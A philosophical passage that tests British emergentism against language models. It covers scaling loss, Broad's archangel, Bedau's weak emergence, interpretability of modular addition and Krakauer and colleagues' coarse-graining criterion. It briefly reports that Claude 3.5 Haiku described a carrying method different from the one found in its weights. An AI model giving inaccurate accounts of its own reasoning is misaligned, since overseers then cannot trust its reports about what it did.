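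All of these extend a trend in something researchers already thought to measure. Lloyd Morgan would not have objected, since he held that emergents become predictable after the first instance. Predicting which new abilities will appear at which loss is harder. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on this scale, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

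Yudkowsky may well be right, but his remark supports only a weak kind of unpredictability. OpenAI had only just published the figures, so outsiders had little to base a prediction on. Their failure to make one does not show that it was impossible.

Even loss has been less regular over time than the scaling curves suggest. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This does not contradict the power law, because the paper plots loss against release date rather than model size, but it makes loss less reliable for forecasting.

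### New to the world or new to the model

Lloyd Morgan held that life and mind were new to the world when they first appeared, whereas a model's ability to add is new only to its family of models. People have been adding for thousands of years, and machines since the seventeenth century. The researchers who tested GPT-3 knew what correct addition would look like but could not tell how large a model would have to be to do it. Alexander's perfect calculator, which could predict everything except new qualities, could have predicted that size.

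A defender might answer that carbon disulphide is a modest example too, and that someone who has tested only small models is in much the same position as a chemist who has seen only carbon and sulphur. This preserves the comparison by making emergence relative to what an observer has seen. That fits Lewes's view that the label depended largely on the state of knowledge, but it conflicts with Lloyd Morgan's view that an emergent expresses a kind of relation that did not exist before.

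Recent models provide better candidates, since some have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. But a new theorem is a new example of a familiar kind of thing. The same seems true in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but said that it had not found entirely new classes of flaws. The internal organisation of a trained network may be new to the world, and Lloyd Morgan's defenders would do better to look there than at what models achieve.

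### Jumps without growth in size

It is often doubtful that recent models crossed the threshold because of their size, though the example of GPT-3 also makes this natural to assume. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because companies also spent far more on the search.

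This is a jump over time, and the index does not measure model size. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Further training of the same model presumably accounts for much of the difference. Earlier models could also write exploits that let an attacker run any code, but they rarely succeeded, so much of the jump was in reliability.

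Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, can raise a model's abilities while its pretraining loss stays the same. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Du and colleagues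 found that models with equal loss performed equally well, but only if they had the same training data and design and no later training.

These figures count more against Wei and colleagues, who defined emergence by size, than against Lloyd Morgan, who never thought that quantity alone produces anything new. He attributed novelty to new relations among the parts, and reinforcement learning changes the strengths of a network's existing connections without adding new ones. Havlík also denies that scale is the only cause. He points out that phase transitions in physics depend on critical conditions such as temperature, and that networks can change suddenly without growing. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly begins to get new ones right. But if an ability can improve this much while pretraining loss stays the same, then loss is not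 the continuous resultant underlying it, and Lloyd Morgan's defenders have to find another.

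## The case that language models do not fit the emergentist metaphysics

Lloyd Morgan's defenders can appeal to the organisation inside a trained network, but his doctrine is also easiest to test there, because engineers can read every number in the network and repeat every step of its calculation. No biologist in 1923 could do this with an organism.

### What a perfect calculator could deduce

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, put the emergentist claim about prediction more exactly than Lloyd Morgan had. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If the properties of silver chloride are emergent, even the archangel could not predict them from complete knowledge of silver, chlorine and all their other compounds, and would have to examine a sample. On the opposite view, which Broad called mechanistic, the archangel could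 deduce how silver chloride behaves from how its parts behave elsewhere. This notion of mechanism is much wider than Lloyd Morgan's. It covers clocks, because someone who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do from its construction and the general laws of springs and rigid bodies.

Broad added that knowing the parts is never enough, because one also needs a law for how their separate effects combine, and people can learn that law only from other wholes. Two taps that each fill a tank at a known rate may deliver less than the sum of those rates when both are open, if they share a pipe. In mechanics, one simple law of combination had held for everything physicists had tried, but in chemistry, as far as Broad knew, each compound had a law of its own. Chemistry was therefore his most plausible example of emergence.

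In a neural network, engineers know the law of combination because they wrote it. A typical artificial neuron computes

y = f(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> + b)

where the x's are its inputs, training sets the w's and b, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The result y then becomes an input to other neurons. The remaining operations in a language model are just as explicit, and Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, says that one can describe what the core model does in precise mathematical terms. An archangel who had studied these operations only in a tiny network could still work out what GPT-3 would answer and, given the training text, the starting weights and the training procedure, which sizes of model would learn to add. By Broad's standard, these abilities are as mechanistic as the behaviour of a clock.

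David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, attributes strong emergence to the British emergentists and calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles of the lower level, as capability jumps in language models have been. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, requires more than surprise. The outcome must be derivable only by simulation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but Bedau lets a simulation take chance events as inputs, so this randomness does not prevent the derivation.

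His main example is the Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal, so anyone who has watched one cycle can work out where it will be after a million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it, which shows that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

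A language model's answer to a sum looks more like the R pentomino. If someone finds a pattern in the weights that serves as a shortcut to the answer, however, the ability is not even weakly emergent. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records the objection of some philosophers that Bedau's notion of weak emergence describes only the limits of knowledge. Bedau insists that it concerns which derivations exist. Neither reading supports Lloyd Morgan, because a derivation exists on both.

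A defender can reply that running a system does not explain it. Someone who read a printout of every multiplication GPT-3 uses to add two numbers would still not know why it can add when smaller models mostly cannot. Bedau largely agrees, granting that such derivations may be too detailed for anyone to survey and can hide a simpler large-scale explanation that holds for many different systems. The defender is right about explanation, but Lloyd Morgan and Broad made a claim about what anyone could know before the first instance, and the archangel could work out in advance that GPT-3 would add. The defender can still ask for a simpler explanation, which researchers may or may not be able to provide.

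Broad's strongest cases of emergence were smells, colours and other felt qualities. He was certain that these were emergent, but unsure about chemistry and life. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could deduce that ammonia dissolves readily in water and causes certain changes in the nose and the olfactory nerves, but not that it smells the way it does, or that it smells at all. Adding correctly only requires producing the right digits, and the archangel could deduce those. A rise in test scores has no bearing on the separate question of whether a language model feels anything.

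### Whether the ability changes the arithmetic

Lloyd Morgan's doctrine of dependence, that lower-level events happen differently when a higher level is present, can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, the higher level overrides the lower-level laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes an earlier passage in which Mill makes a similar claim, that living bodies obey mechanical and chemical laws except to the extent that the laws of life counteract them. If so, a chemist who could track every molecule in a cell would find some that do not behave as chemistry predicts.

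An engineer could make the corresponding check on a network by recording every number while a large model adds 36 and 59, then recomputing each neuron by itself from its recorded inputs. The results would agree, apart from rounding, because the formula for a neuron has no term for the size of the network or for what the network can do. Havlík points out that rounding varies with the hardware, but those differences come from the chips, not from the ability to add.

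Training is a more promising candidate for dependence. The procedure measures the whole network's error and adjusts each weight to reduce it, so what the whole network can do affects how its parts change. But engineers wrote that rule too, and it doesn't change when the network learns to add.

Lloyd Morgan's claim holds for language models if he meant only that organisation steers events, as thought guides perception. Whether a neuron becomes active depends on the rest of the network. The same is true of a program that sorts a list of names, where the result of each comparison determines which names are compared next. Bedau accepts this modest sort of downward causation, in which the whole acts only through its parts, but calls the stronger sort "uncomfortably like magic". He also complains that defenders of the stronger sort kept citing the same few papers, then about 25 years old, as evidence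 that science needed it.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim makes a related argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if the lower-level state is enough to bring about whatever happens next, the emergent property has nothing left to cause. Philosophers dispute how far this argument counts against emergent causes in minds. In a neural network, the lower-level state is clearly enough, because the numbers in one layer, together with the weights, determine the numbers in the next.

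Alexander's view fits language models better because it requires fewer assumptions. He identified a quality with its configuration and expected the laws of physics to hold throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him with Mill and Broad, for whom emergence adds new causes. Alexander still thought that mental qualities make a difference, arguing that a nervous process would not have its specific character if it were not also mental. One can say the same of a network, whose weights would have to be different if it could not add. If the ability to add is simply a certain configuration of weights, it raises no difficulty about deduction or extra forces.

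The drawback is that the word "emergent" then means very little. Alexander's calculator could predict everything except qualities. That omission is serious when the quality is felt, but an ability to add involves nothing beyond what the calculator could predict.

### Accepting and explaining

Alexander also held that an emergent quality cannot be explained and calls for natural piety. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, attacks a very similar attitude. He objects to "emergence" as an explanation in its own right, though he accepts saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows, as when chemistry arises from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. He argues that everything larger than a quark is emergent in the usual sense, so learning that intelligence is emergent allows no new predictions. In his view, the word gives people "a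 sacred mystery to worship" and satisfies their curiosity without explaining anything.

Part of Yudkowsky's criticism does not apply to Alexander, who never offered emergence as an explanation. The charge of worship is fairer, since "piety" was Alexander's own word. Broad, who was much friendlier to emergence than Yudkowsky, also made fun of natural piety, calling it the "philosophic jam" with which people swallow ultimate differences whole. He had in mind the old belief that no difference in structure explains why oxygen and hydrogen differ. He noted that nothing can compel anyone to accept such a belief, because a hidden structure is always possible.

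But Broad also answered the complaint about predictions. He held that a law connecting a lower level with a higher one, once discovered, is as good as any other for making predictions and suggesting experiments. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found is a modest example, since it indicates when other models trained on the same text will begin to improve. By contrast, we can't predict anything further from the statement that addition "emerged" in the largest GPT-3 model.

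Researchers in interpretability, who study the internal workings of trained networks, have meanwhile explained some abilities. An early success came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues, among them Steinhardt, worked out how a small network does modular addition with numbers that wrap round at 113. The network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, which amounts to placing the numbers round a circle. It then in effect uses a formula from school trigonometry,

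cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and its counterpart for sines, and gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos w(a + b − c). The score is highest when c is the right answer, and by using several values of w at once the network makes that answer stand out from the rest.

This network groks, but Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric method formed gradually before the network's scores suddenly rose, and that the rise came as training removed the memorised answers. Like the glider's four-step cycle, the method is a shortcut. Someone who has found it in the weights can predict the network's answers without running it on every pair of numbers.

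Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) traced the same kind of task in a full-sized model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network computes the approximate total while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not the method the researchers found inside it.

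Such accounts are partial, and researchers construct them after observing the behavior they explain. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a passage that *Large Language Models and Emergence* quotes, they also remarked on the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. Havlík goes further and extends his claim about neurons and abilities to mechanistic accounts, which he thinks only describe the activity of the parts in more detail.

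The results on modular addition are evidence against Havlík's claim, at least for one small network. Elsewhere the gaps show that explanation is hard, while Alexander said that it was impossible. Nobody foresaw the trigonometric method, but once researchers found it, they could check it against the weights and did not have to simply accept that the network gets its sums right. Alexander left some room for this. He wrote that until the constellation is known, what is special to life may "elude the piecemeal application" of physics and chemistry. Interpretability researchers can fairly be described as trying to find the constellation.

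### What happened to chemistry

Later science is also supposed to have explained chemistry, the emergentists' favourite example. McLaughlin argued in 1992 that British emergentism rested on no philosophical mistake and that scientific advances brought it down. Broad's book came out in 1925, just before the main breakthroughs in quantum mechanics, and by 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London had used the new theory to calculate the bond in a hydrogen molecule. On this account, the emergentists mistook a gap in knowledge for a feature of nature, and anyone who calls a language model's abilities inexplicable today risks doing the same.

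Hilbert and Sartenaer call the history a myth. They searched the period's literature and found no text that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Several scientists thought it supported the view. In 1926 the entomologist W. M. Wheeler listed quantum theory among the signs that emergence was gaining recognition, and in 1933 the physicist Niels Bohr wrote that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that nobody can explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer think philosophers caused emergentism's decline. Critics argued from the start that emergentists had to choose between disguised materialism and dualism, and the logical empiricists, who wanted a single unified science, objected to facts that cannot be explained. Yudkowsky was therefore repeating a much older complaint.

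They make a good case about why people gave up the doctrine, but they expressly do not address McLaughlin's further claim that it is false. Even in chemistry, the scientific question is not quite settled. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, describes a long-standing problem in deriving the structure of molecules strictly from quantum mechanics. Compounds with the same formula but different structures have the same Hamiltonian, the operator that represents a system's total energy, so a chemist cannot tell them apart from the Hamiltonian alone. Broad had mentioned one such pair, acetone and propionaldehyde.

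Chemistry is thus a weaker precedent than McLaughlin suggests, but the case against emergence in language models does not depend on it. A network's code and weights specify its structure completely, so the archangel would find it easier to deduce a language model's behavior than acetone's.

### Coarse-graining inside the model

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell still apply the word "emergence" to language models but change the test for it. They would call an ability emergent only if it comes with a new coarse-grained representation inside the network, one that predicts the model's behaviour without reference to individual weights. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with a few large-scale variables that still predict what happens. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from a few bulk properties, such as its total mass and pressure,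 without following any molecules. A jump in a score, however sharp, cannot establish that a network has such a representation. A computer program that works only once its last loop is in place also improves suddenly, and they do not count that as emergence.

One possible case is OthelloGPT, a network that learned only from sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type often used for images. The statistical pattern of its weights changes in kind at the point where its error, after rising, begins to fall again. The modular-addition network also looks like a good candidate, since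 a handful of sines and cosines predicts nearly everything it does.

This test is almost the reverse of Alexander's, because Krakauer and colleagues call an ability emergent only if it has a compact description. When interpretability researchers succeed in explaining an ability, their result therefore supports calling it emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, but counts against emergence in Alexander's.

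Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce the order, as in crystals and magnets. In "knowledge-in" emergence, much of the structure comes from complex surroundings, as it does in organisms, brains and language models. A model's training text already contains much of what people know, and the more it contains, the less remarkable it is that the model can do what people do. In the extreme case, training would only copy the structure of the data into the weights, and nothing would have emerged.

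That is a good reason to be less surprised by what models can do, but it does not rule out emergence, as Krakauer and colleagues accept. Their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocks of birds and the trails insect colonies follow to find food, although evolution shaped every bird and insect. Living things and minds, on which Lloyd Morgan built his case, belong on the same list. The data also cannot fully explain a jump in ability, since the GPT-3 models all learned from the same text and only the largest learned to add reliably.
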